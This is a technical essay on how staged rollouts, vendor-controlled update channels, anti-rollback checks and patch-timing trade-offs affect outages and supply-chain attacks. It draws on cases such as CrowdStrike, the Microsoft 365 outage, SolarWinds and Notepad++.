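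Cisco Meraki emails administrators at least a week before a firmware upgrade. At the scheduled time, the device downloads the new firmware into one half of its memory while running from the other half, then restarts, which takes about a minute. If the new firmware does not load, or the device cannot reach Cisco's cloud afterwards, it automatically returns to the old version. This is a good safeguard, and the Windows machines that crashed in July 2024 lacked one like it.

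The safeguard only catches faults that stop the device from loading its firmware or connecting. A version that connects normally but drops one phone call in a hundred would pass. The safeguard can also reverse a good upgrade if a switch restarts while the firewall it depends on for internet access is restarting too. Cisco therefore advises upgrading the firewall first.

Customers can stage these upgrades, and Cisco encourages them to start with a laboratory and a few pilot networks. Suppose the example firm upgrades one of its ten offices on 1 June and postpones the other nine until 1 July. If a fault appears on 10 June, the firm can return the first office to its previous version and cancel the other upgrades. If the fault appears on 20 June, the other nine offices still haven't been upgraded, but the firm can't roll back the first because Cisco allows rollback for only 14 days.

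Waiting too long makes the eventual upgrade harder. In Cisco's example, a switch running version 9.27 must install 10.35 before it can install 11.30. Cisco recommends planning two upgrades a year, with a minimum of one.

Customers have no comparable control over the dashboard. Cisco updates it and the systems behind it without customer action, much as cloud providers change their shared services.

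### The server beneath a rented Azure machine

Someone who rents a virtual machine does not control the host, the physical server the machine runs on. The provider updates the host's firmware and its hypervisor, the program that divides the host into virtual machines.

Microsoft says most of these updates don't affect customers. When one does, Azure usually pauses the virtual machine for less than ten seconds or moves the running machine to an updated host. But neither method works for the N series, Azure's GPU machines, so an update that briefly pauses an ordinary machine may force a GPU machine to restart.

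If a restart is necessary, Microsoft notifies the customer and gives them a period in which to choose when it happens. The same Microsoft page gives the usual period as 35 days in one place and four weeks in another, so customers should plan for four weeks. The period may be shorter for urgent maintenance. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China gives a typical period of 14 days when Microsoft is retiring the hardware.

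Customers get more control if they rent a whole physical server (a dedicated host) or a virtual machine that has a server to itself (an isolated virtual machine). According to Microsoft's *Managing VM updates with Maintenance Configurations*, they can choose any time within 35 days to apply updates that don't need a restart. After that, Azure applies the updates automatically. Microsoft can also override their schedule for a severe security problem. When customers start an update, Azure applies everything that is pending, so they can't accept a security fix without the unrelated changes.

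Thirty-five days is long enough for staging. A firm with two dedicated hosts could update one on the first day, watch it for four weeks and then update the other. But it is too short to cover a 120-day job. If a new update were always waiting, a firm that postponed each one as long as possible would still have to update on about days 35, 70 and 105.

### The server beneath a rented Amazon machine

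Amazon built its current servers, the Nitro System, so that customers cannot change the firmware. Each server has a main board, where customers' programs run, and one or more Nitro Cards, which are separate small computers that handle networking, storage and management. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the main card, called the Nitro Controller, checks the BIOS, the management controller's firmware and all other system firmware before the main processors can start. A chip on the main board blocks those processors from writing firmware, even if the customer rents the whole machine without a hypervisor.

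This restriction prevents one customer from altering a server's firmware and leaving the altered version for the next. But it also means customers cannot keep an old version they prefer.

Amazon can replace the firmware on the Nitro Cards, and the hypervisor, while customers' machines are running. It says the effect is almost imperceptible, and it describes no notice to customers and no setting to delay these live updates. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes reviews by at least one other engineer, automated tests, and a signing key accessible only through the automated release system. Amazon then stages the changes itself, in waves across zones and regions, and unusual behaviour triggers an automatic rollback. This is AWS's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the rollback has been needed.

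Some BIOS updates still require AWS to restart or stop a customer's machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page* says that customers get notice of these events and can usually reschedule them if the hardware is healthy. Customers can also stop and start the machine early, which moves it to a new host if the event is a scheduled stop. AWS's *Reschedule a scheduled event for an EC2 instance* says that the new date can be no later than a deadline AWS sets for each event. AWS publishes no general limit on how long customers can delay.

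Customers who rent a dedicated host from AWS do not get the 35 days that Azure offers. *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts now support automated maintenance on rare degradation* (AWS, 2023) said AWS would schedule maintenance for two weeks after notifying the customer. AWS's current documentation, *Host maintenance for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host*, also describes a faster method, in which AWS moves running machines to a replacement host within 24 hours without restarting them.

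A customer may also rent servers through an intermediary. VMware describes the firmware updates for a service that runs its software on Amazon's servers as automated and "unscheduled". The service adds a spare host, moves work off an old one and restarts it, then waits a day before restarting the next. The wait gives useful time for faults to appear before the update reaches another host, but the customer does not choose when the process begins.

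| Question | Installed by hand | Cisco Meraki | Azure dedicated host | Amazon Nitro host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator get notice? | Yes | Yes, at least a week | Yes, it can check for pending updates | Only of scheduled events such as restarts |
| Can it try the change on a subset? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more than one host | Not for live updates |
| Can it delay the change? | Without limit | By a month at a time | By 35 days | Live updates no; restarts until Amazon's deadline |
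| Can it refuse the change? | Yes | Until a mandatory upgrade | No | No |
| Can it reverse the change? | Often, but see below | For 14 days, to the previous version | No documented way | No, only Amazon can |

Only installation by hand gives the owner an operator-enforced gate. The controls in the other columns are vendor-enforced.

### Anti-rollback counters

Vendors have a security reason to prevent owners from reinstalling old firmware. An intruder could install an old version with a known vulnerability, and it would pass the signature check because the vendor signed it. Many devices therefore also compare a counter in the file being installed with one already on the device.

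*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by the moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, explains that Intel's microcode carries a security version number. The processor rejects any microcode update whose number is lower than the current one. Intel may raise the number when it fixes a security problem.

Suppose Intel releases three updates, with invented numbers:

| Update | Purpose | Security version number |
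|---|---|---|
| A | First release | 3 |
| B | Fixes a minor bug | 3 |
| C | Closes a security hole | 4 |

An owner can go back from B to A, because both have the number 3, but cannot load B over C. If C slows down an important program, the owner may have to put up with it until Intel releases a better version.

This check may not be permanent. A processor loses its loaded microcode when it powers off and reloads it from the BIOS at the next start, so on some servers an older BIOS may bring back older microcode. Other devices record the lowest version they will accept in fuses, tiny links inside a chip that nobody can restore once blown. Owners of these devices have to find any problem before installing the update on all of them, so trying it on a single machine first is especially valuable.

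### Attestation and the cost of staying on an old version

Even an owner who can keep old firmware may lose business by doing so. In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of the software and firmware it is running, which a remote party uses to decide whether to trust the machine.

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. The server has Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a virtual machine so that even the cloud provider should not be able to read its memory. The hospital keeps the records encrypted and releases the key only after this check:

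1. The server produces a signed report, called a quote, that identifies its firmware versions and the hospital's virtual machine.
2. The hospital's checking program obtains reference data from Intel, which shows the versions that Intel considers current.
3. The program compares the two and returns a result such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".
4. The hospital's own policy determines whether an out-of-date server gets the key.

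If the provider has kept old firmware, its server still runs perfectly well, but the hospital may refuse to use it.

Intel eases this pressure with a grace period. It published new reference data for TDX on 10 February 2026, but will not make it the default until 10 February 2027. In early December 2026, a checking program that requests the default still gets data that Intel first published in August 2025. Intel explains in its technical details on attestation that declaring machines out of date immediately could deny service to a large share of users.

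The grace period also has a drawback for the hospital. Fortanix, a security company, objected that several sets of reference data were valid at once and that a customer relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell them apart. A provider could therefore postpone a security fix without the customer knowing. The sets were once at most six weeks apart, but Intel extended this to six months and then to twelve. Intel has since let users request a particular set by number, so a careful customer can insist on the newest.

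The strictest customer or network that a machine serves can set a much earlier deadline than Intel's. Phala Network (2026), which runs protected machines of this kind, announced a firmware update for 1 April 2026, seven weeks after Intel published its February data. Phala warned that outdated firmware would make quotes fail and lead to temporary restrictions on the affected machines. To avoid this, it planned to restart them, with up to three hours of downtime for customers.

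Some owners cannot update in time even if they want to. Intel's *Encountered Error* describes a machine that repeatedly failed attestation because it was out of date, and the remedy includes installing the latest BIOS from the server's maker. If the maker takes two months to release that BIOS, as many did in the SGX.Fail study, a strict customer could reject the machine for most of that time.

Old processors eventually have no update to install. Intel stops looking for security problems in a processor after a published end-of-servicing date. Intel says that when it next issues new reference data after that date, the processor can no longer get a positive result from the newest set. A customer who insists on the newest data will then reject the machine whatever firmware it runs, and the owner can fix this only by replacing the processor.

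### Two buses inside a mountain

Most of this evidence comes from vendors' own documentation, but in 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested for itself what a manufacturer could access remotely on electric buses. The buses' connection to the manufacturer resembles that of cloud-managed network equipment, but uses a SIM card instead of an office internet connection.

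Ruter took two buses into a mine at Franzefoss in Sandvika for a test called "Lion Cage", Bus-News reported. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. The rock blocked all radio signals, according to ScandAsia, so the engineers could examine the buses without outside interference. They wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could affect the bus remotely.

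Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* found that the cameras were not connected to the internet, but that Yutong could reach each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. That connection also led to the system controlling the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not be updated remotely, so a technician had to connect to it physically.

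Experts also found security holes in a software update platform used by Yutong and other companies. The platform's provider has since fixed them.

Yutong disputes part of this, saying remote updates need the operator's explicit approval and cover only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong also told a newspaper it stores the data in Germany, encrypts it and uses it only for maintenance and improvement.

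Both accounts may be partly true, because Ruter described what the connection made possible and Yutong described how it uses the connection. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, or that Ruter's own engineers had stopped one over the mobile link. But if only Yutong's systems enforce the approval step, that step is just a vendor-enforced setting. The test covered only one bus of each make, and the VDL was three years older, so it is weak evidence about Chinese and European buses in general.

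Ruter's remedy does not depend on settling this dispute. The Yutong bus had only one route between the outside world and its critical systems, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter began building firewalls under its own control and a way to hold back incoming signals, so that it could examine updates before they reached the bus. How much Ruter can learn from the updates will depend on whether Yutong encrypts them, but Ruter can delay them without Yutong's cooperation. Ruter expects this to get harder with the next generation of buses, whose systems will be more closely connected.

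## What faults does staging catch, and what does delay cost?

Staging catches faults that appear soon after installation on a fair share of machines. It often misses rare faults, and it cannot catch a latent fault whose trigger arrives after the rollout has finished, which is how Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026. Delaying a security update also gives attackers more time to use the hole it fixes. A delay of several days is probably reasonable for many ordinary updates, but it is far too long when attackers are already using the hole.

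### How many canaries are enough?

Suppose a faulty update makes each machine fail with probability q during the bake time, and that the machines fail independently. One machine stays healthy with probability 1 − q, and k machines all stay healthy with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one of k canaries reveals the fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.05, 20 canaries reveal the fault 64% of the time and 100 canaries reveal it 99.4% of the time. Rarer faults are much harder to find:

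| Chance that each machine fails | 10 canaries | 20 canaries | 100 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

As a rule of thumb, a firm needs about 3/q canaries for a 95% chance of catching a fault that hits a fraction q of machines. For a fault that hits one machine in 1,000, that means about 3,000 canaries, three times as many machines as the example firm owns.

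A longer bake time raises q. If a fault occurs at a steady rate, watching ten machines for ten days provides as much evidence as watching 100 machines for one day. But if the fault appears only when the accounts department closes the month's books, watching 100 machines for one day mid-month will miss it.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that machines fail independently and that someone notices every failure. Ten identical laptops may all fail or all survive, so testing on ten may reveal little more than testing on one. If users report only half of the failures, a q of 0.05 is effectively 0.025, and 20 canaries reveal the fault only 40% of the time.

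### A 1% ring in July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed almost every machine that loaded it, so q was close to 1 and a few canaries would have been enough to reveal the fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

That figure holds only if the rollout stops before the second ring. If CrowdStrike had used rings of 1%, 10% and 100% with half an hour between them, and still taken 78 minutes to replace the file, the last ring would have started after 60 minutes and most of the machines would have crashed anyway. With two-hour waits, only the first ring would have received the file. Short waits are safe only if an automatic check stops the rollout, for instance when many sensors stop reporting just after an update.

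### Three faults that outlasted their rollouts

In the formula, q depends on the conditions as well as the update. Until something triggers a latent fault, q is zero, and however many canaries there are, watching them will not reveal the fault.

| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the defective code | 28 February 2024 | From 29 May 2025 | July 2026 |
| First serious failure | 19 July 2024 | 12 June 2025 | 12 November 2026 |
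| Time without harm | Almost five months | Two weeks | More than three months |
| Trigger | A new pattern in a data file | A policy with blank fields | Heavy load on too few servers |
| How the trigger spread | To all online Windows sensors in one release | To all regions within seconds | From failed servers to healthy ones |

A longer bake time would have helped only if it had lasted until the trigger came. A firm that had tried CrowdStrike's version 7.11 on ten test machines for five months before installing it elsewhere would have lost only those ten in July. But no firm could hold back every release for that long, and an attacker who tampers with an update can delay the malicious code even longer.

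Latent faults can also appear after the rollback period ends. Customers have seven days to roll back a Kubernetes upgrade on Amazon and 14 days for Cisco Meraki firmware. The Google fault, the quickest of the three to appear, took two weeks.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Connections to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, first pass through a group of gateway servers that many other Microsoft 365 services also use. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made specifically for these servers. The fix passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

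A defect that caused lock contention led to the Microsoft 365 outage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. A lock lets only one part of a program change shared data at a time, while the other parts wait. A server with more processor cores runs more parts at once, so more of them compete for the same lock. Under enough load, this competition used up the server's processor time and memory, and the server stopped responding.

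Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker machines with fewer cores. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic differed from real traffic. More test machines of the same kind would not have helped. Even the newer production servers had shown no problem, because their load had never been high enough.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report, names three conditions that came together on 12 November:

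1. Some of the gateway's servers were out of service. The preliminary report had put the loss at nearly 14% of capacity.
2. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Exchange Online used.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says its service should normally cope with all three at once, and that there would have been no disruption without the defect. This is plausible, but the service had less spare capacity than usual. If 100 servers share the load and 14 go offline, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than before. If 20 of those lock up, the remaining 66 each carry about 52% more than at the start, even without the extra Teams traffic or the daily peak.

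Microsoft attributed the missing servers to an unrelated problem from the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final one. If maintenance was the cause, Microsoft had more control over the timing, since it could have put the servers back before the peak or postponed the work.

The Teams traffic had moved automatically about 15 hours before the outage, in what Office Watch describes as a routine step. That gave the new arrangement, in effect, a 15-hour bake time. It handled the working day in Asia and most of the one in Europe, but had not yet carried a North American morning's traffic. Whatever its length, a bake time for a change in load should include the busiest hours.

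The failure began at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York. When a server stopped responding, the system sent that server's traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

Recovery was slow for two reasons. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, much as it had overloaded Google's database in Iowa. Microsoft also could not quickly reverse the change with its usual tools, including rollback and feature flags, because the change was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

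Microsoft began installing the fix at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. According to Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, it took groups of servers offline, updated and restarted them, and gradually returned them to service, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, though according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until the following morning.

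Not every customer was down for that long. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, says the outage affected his organisation for nearly 18 hours. Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the news site Neowin.

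Customers could do very little because the fix was on Microsoft's servers, which left them nothing to test in July or repair in November. Exchange Online was also too large for Microsoft to move to another gateway.

### Staging data and load

These three cases suggest that engineers should stage any change that can make a program do something it has not done before, whether the change is new code, a data file, a setting, a move of traffic or a new model of server. CrowdStrike and Google could have stopped their outages early by staging the data that triggered them, while Microsoft would have needed to stage the load.

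Load is harder to stage than data. Engineers can move traffic in steps and hold each step through a busy period, but not always when a service has just failed and its users must be moved elsewhere. They can rehearse the move beforehand, at peak hours, on the newest hardware and with a seventh of the servers switched off. They can also keep a few servers permanently busier than the rest, so that a fault like Microsoft's stops those first.

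Limiting how much work a server accepts also helps. A gateway that rejects one request in five annoys some users, but it can keep serving the others and does not send its whole load to the next server. Microsoft's automatic redistribution is a sensible way to handle one broken server, but it did harm in this case because all the servers shared the defect.

### When the customer's own canary sees more

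The vendor's canary is far more likely than the example firm's ten test machines to catch a rare fault that can affect any machine. If a fault hits one machine in 1,000, a vendor with 10,000 canaries is almost certain to see at least one failure, while the firm has a 1% chance.

The firm does better with faults that depend on its own setup. Suppose an update crashes any machine that runs a particular laboratory program. The program is on 200 of the firm's 1,000 machines but only one in 100,000 of the vendor's customers' machines. If both choose their canaries at random:

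- The vendor's 10,000 canaries have about a 10% chance of including even one machine with the program, and its staff might dismiss a single crash as bad luck.
- Twenty canaries at the firm have a 99% chance of including at least one.

A firm can improve its set of canaries by including at least one machine for each important program and hardware model. Canaries are most useful when the firm's machines are unusual and the canaries run under a realistic load. A firm with ordinary laptops and office programs gains much less, because the vendor or another customer will probably find the fault first.

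### The expected loss from waiting

A firm that waits before installing a security update gives other people time to find its faults, but it also gives attackers more time to use the hole. Its expected loss after waiting t days is:

L(t) = F(t) × C + B(t) × D

F(t) is the chance that the update, if installed on day t, still has an undiscovered fault that will hurt the firm, and C is the cost of that failure. B(t) is the chance that someone has broken in through the hole by day t, and D is the cost of the break-in. As t increases, F falls and B rises.

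The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of a harmful fault on the day of release, and this chance shrinks by about 18% a day as other customers find problems. A failure would cost the firm $500,000 and a break-in $5 million. The table compares a security hole that has a 0.01% daily chance of leading to a break-in with one that has a 0.1% daily chance because attackers are already using it.

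| Days waited | Expected cost of a bad update | Total for the ordinary hole | Total for the hole already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | $8,200 | $8,700 | $13,200 |
| 3 | $5,500 | $7,000 | $20,500 |
| 7 | $2,500 | $6,000 | $37,500 |
| 14 | $600 | $7,600 | $70,600 |
| 30 | Almost nothing | $15,000 | $150,000 |

For the ordinary hole, the best wait is about a week. If attackers are already using the hole, the firm should install the update at once, even though the update is just as likely to be faulty. A policy of always waiting a week would cost the firm $27,500 more in this second case than installing the update immediately.

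Staging reduces C. If the firm updates only ten of its 1,000 machines on the first day, a bad update might cost $5,000 rather than $500,000, and the expected cost of trying it falls from $10,000 to $100. The firm can then learn about the update immediately, without relying on others to find its faults. This also helps everyone else, because waiting for others to find faults works only if enough of them update early.

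### Two studies of patch timing

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues modelled this trade-off in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). They compared the expected cost of applying a patch (the work itself, plus the chance of a bad patch times the cost of recovery) with the expected cost of leaving the hole open. They advised administrators to patch as soon as the first cost was no higher than the second.

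That rule is easy to use, but it does not always give the lowest total loss, contrary to what Beattie and colleagues suggest. The total is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much break-in risk as it removes in fault risk, which can happen before or after the two costs become equal. For the hole in the table above that attackers are already using, the costs become equal after about a day and a half. Waiting until then gives an expected loss of about $14,900, compared with $10,000 for installing the update immediately.

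To estimate how often patches go wrong, they worked through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue of security holes. For each entry, one of them read the linked notices and recorded whether the vendor had replaced its patch and how long that took. Shostack, a co-author, later wrote on a security mailing list that about one patch in six needed replacing at some point, mostly within about 30 days.

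That is a high rate, but a replaced patch is not necessarily harmful, and an administrator may never notice a small mistake in it. The data is also from 2002, so it is weak evidence of how often today's vendors make mistakes. One Microsoft patch in the data was harmless for four months, so someone who had waited 30 days would have seen nothing wrong. Once Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows 2000, installing the patch would disable many of the service pack's updates.

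Later work added detail to the model. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, for example, borrowed methods from macroeconomics and treated arriving patches as shocks to both the secrecy of a firm's data and the availability of its systems. But using such a model still requires a realistic estimate of how quickly attackers strike.

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used real attacks to estimate the risk of delaying updates in *Software Updates Strategies*. They read more than 500 reports and built a database of 350 campaigns run from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that attack chosen targets. For five common Windows programs, including Office and Acrobat Reader, they compared attack dates with update dates to work out whether a firm following a given update policy would still have been vulnerable.

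Firms that waited one month to update had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised compared with firms that updated immediately, and firms that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. The probabilities rise by a smaller factor. If 20% of attacks compromised a firm that updated immediately, about 55% would compromise a firm that waited one month, and about 69% would compromise a firm that waited three months.

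Even a firm that updated immediately was still exposed to 14% to 33% of the attacks, because some groups exploit vulnerabilities before a fix exists. But most campaigns used vulnerabilities that were already public, which surprised people who thought these groups relied on secret ones.

The most useful result for operators is that a firm installing only the versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities needed 12% of all the updates, and its odds of compromise were not significantly different from those of a firm installing every version. An operator could therefore install security fixes quickly and delay other updates. Vendors often make this difficult by bundling the two, as Azure does when it applies all pending updates to a dedicated host together.

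The study covers only desktop programs, one of which (Flash Player) has been discontinued, and its figures apply only to firms that such a group attacks. It also assumes that an attacker who finds one vulnerability patched does not try another, which probably makes prompt updating look somewhat better than it is. The shortest delay it examines is a month, so it can't show whether the 72-hour delay that CrowdStrike now allows is dangerous.

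### The PHP fixes of October 2026

More recent evidence suggests that a month is now a very long delay. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. Security researchers had found them in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

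News of the security holes leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Limiting access is a useful alternative to installing an update untested or leaving a hole open. It lowers the risk of a break-in while the operator tests the fix, though visitors lose some of the service.

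By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). That was within five days of the fix, so a firm that waited 30 days to install it would have left its sites open for at least another 25 days.

This is one case, and decoys are easier to break into than a well-run website. It supports installing such a fix within days or preferably sooner, but it doesn't show that a few hours of testing would have been reckless. Even a short delay may become riskier, because AI models that help researchers find holes can presumably help attackers use them. The attacks in Di Tizio and colleagues' database happened before such models were available.

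### The vendors' case for pushing updates

Vendors have a better case for pushing updates than customers sometimes admit. Once a vendor releases a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Customers who wait are then running a program whose weakness is public. A slow rollout has the same problem, because attackers can study the fix sent to the first ring and use what they learn to break into systems in the last ring.

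Many customers also do no testing during a delay. Di Tizio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which firms took more than 200 days to bring 90% of their machines up to the latest safe version. A dental practice with 12 computers and no IT staff will not try each update on a few machines first, and is almost certainly safer if the vendor updates its machines automatically. Other computer users are safer too, because attackers use compromised machines to attack them.

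Detection rules lose their value especially quickly. In a small example from the November outage, Microsoft's email security service could not get new threat intelligence. The service normally removes malicious messages that it recognises only after delivery, and Slashdot reports that these removals came late as a result. A customer who deliberately delays such data accepts a similar gap in protection with each update.

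Letting customers choose versions also makes testing harder. If they could keep each of four content categories at any of five versions, the vendor would have to support 625 combinations, or 1,875 with three releases of the main program. It could not test them all thoroughly, and some would contain hidden faults that no customer would encounter if they all ran the same versions.

These are strong reasons to push updates by default and keep delays short, but much weaker reasons to send an update to every machine at once. In the earlier example of a hole that attackers are already using, each day of waiting costs the firm $5,000, so a two-hour wait costs about $420. The table assumed that faults come to light at a steady rate, but faults that crash machines usually show within minutes. If a quarter of bad updates have such faults, and the vendor withdraws those updates within two hours, the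 wait saves the firm about $2,500. Immediate release would cost the firm less only if break-ins were about six times as likely, or if the vendor's own first ring had already caught nearly all such faults.

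## How could an attacker use a vendor's update channel?

An attacker who controls a vendor's update channel can run programs on every machine that takes updates from it, with all the privileges of the vendor's software. Staging gives customers some protection if everyone receives the same bad update and somebody notices it quickly, but much less if the update shows no sign of harm for weeks or goes to only a few targets.

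An attack through a vendor's update channel can spread quickly. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that an attacker uploaded fake versions of cPGuard, a security suite for Linux web servers, to the vendor's update storage early on 2 November 2026. In a little over 70 minutes, about 2,950 customers' servers installed the fake update and ran it as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine. Each server fetched the update itself, so the attacker did not have to break into any of them. The update copied scrambled passwords, login keys and cloud storage keys, and left a hidden way back in.

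According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the vendor noticed within 12 hours. It then used the same channel to send a clean update, which removed the hidden access but could not undo the theft of the keys.

### Signatures that passed and signatures nobody checked

As with firmware, a vendor's signature on an update cannot reveal tampering that happened before the vendor signed it. Attackers broke into SolarWinds, which makes the network-management program Orion, and added a backdoor (a hidden means of remote control) while the company was building its updates. SolarWinds signed the result on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The update therefore passed every customer's signature check.

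An attacker's job is easier when updates are not strictly checked. In January 2026, attackers put a malicious file on an update server of eScan, an Indian antivirus program. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) found that the file's signature was fake and invalid, yet customers' machines ran it. The updater in Notepad++, a free text editor, did not properly verify its downloads until December 2025, according to the developer's statement in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). Strict signature checks would probably have stopped the attacks on both programs.

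### The same update for everyone

On 27 June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to other countries. It looked like ransomware, but its creators had made the data very hard to recover, even for victims who paid. It first arrived through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. ESET (2017) found a backdoor in three of that year's M.E.Doc updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The updates in between were clean.

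The attackers sent ransomware to M.E.Doc users on 18 May, and NotPetya on 27 June. ESET's dates show which version a firm would have been running on each day:

| Firm's policy | On 18 May | On 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once | Clean | Backdoored |
| Wait two days | Backdoored | Backdoored |
| Wait seven days | Clean | Clean |

In May, waiting two days to install updates was worse than not waiting, because a firm that waited would still have had the backdoored version when the ransomware came. The vendor had released a clean version on 17 May, which ESET suspects the attackers did not expect, and most users had installed it before the attack. Waiting a week would have avoided both attacks, but only by luck, since nobody had found the backdoor by then. A firm that waited a week would still have run the April backdoor for about ten days.

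The SolarWinds attackers tested the company's update channel before using it to deliver a backdoor. In October 2019, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update to its Orion software containing the attackers' test code, Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The attackers wanted to know whether they could alter Orion without alerting its developers. The backdoor followed in 2020 and reached nearly 18,000 customers, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The attackers, whom the US government identifies as Russia's foreign intelligence service, exploited only a smaller group of valuable targets. FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, exposed the operation after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020.

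The eScan attack was discovered in less than a day. The compromised server delivered the malicious file for about two hours on 20 January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). Kaspersky saw infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia. The security company Morphisec says the attack targeted all of its customers who ran eScan, while eScan's maker says only a small subset of eScan customers received the file. Both could be true, since the file came from a regional server. The malware also blocked further eScan updates, so some customers had to get the repair from eScan's maker and install it by hand.

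### An update for a few targets

From June 2025, attackers used a compromised hosting provider to redirect some Notepad++ update requests to their own servers. Most users still got the genuine program. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) found attacks on only about a dozen machines, including ones at a government organisation in the Philippines and a financial organisation in El Salvador. The attackers changed their methods about once a month. By early December 2025, the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations with break-ins that began with Notepad++, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

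Other customers' experience is little help against an attack aimed at chosen victims. Nearly all of Notepad++'s millions of users could install an update safely, but that would not show whether the file sent to a victim was safe.

An organisation could still protect itself by distributing the program internally. Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks* reports that people who manually downloaded the installer from the official website were not affected. The University of Michigan sends its own copy of Notepad++ to the machines it manages, according to its *ITS IA Advisory* (2026). If every machine gets the same file from the organisation and the built-in updater is off, an attacker has no individual update requests to redirect.

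Attackers can also limit a malicious update's reach by sending it only briefly. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a Windows backup tool. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) found that each change lasted only five to ten minutes before the genuine files returned, so an investigator who checked the server an hour later would have found nothing wrong.

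Even so, ManageEngine exposed the attack after its security software recorded the same suspicious installation on the machines of just two customers, unrelated and in different countries, according to its own account in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar and Somasundaram, 2026). ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June, but AOMEI initially blamed tampering with the files in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more, and on 20 October AOMEI said it had not yet identified or notified infected customers, according to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026).

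An attacker can send everyone the same file and still harm only a few. In 2018, hackers sent a malicious ASUS update to potentially hundreds of thousands of computers but seemed interested in only a few hundred, as The Record's *Notepad++ hijacked by suspected state-sponsored hackers* reports. The M.E.Doc backdoor collected each organisation's official identification number, so the attackers could choose which ones to attack.

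The chance to stage these updates, and the value of doing so, varied a great deal:

| Case | Time to discovery | Could customers have staged it? | Would that have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | About ten weeks | Not with automatic updates on | Only a well-timed delay |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About eight months | Yes, administrators installed it themselves | Very little |
| Notepad++, 2025 | About six months | Yes, by distributing the installer | Yes, by avoiding the built-in updater |
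| eScan, January 2026 | Less than a day | Not with automatic updates on | Yes, with a day's delay |
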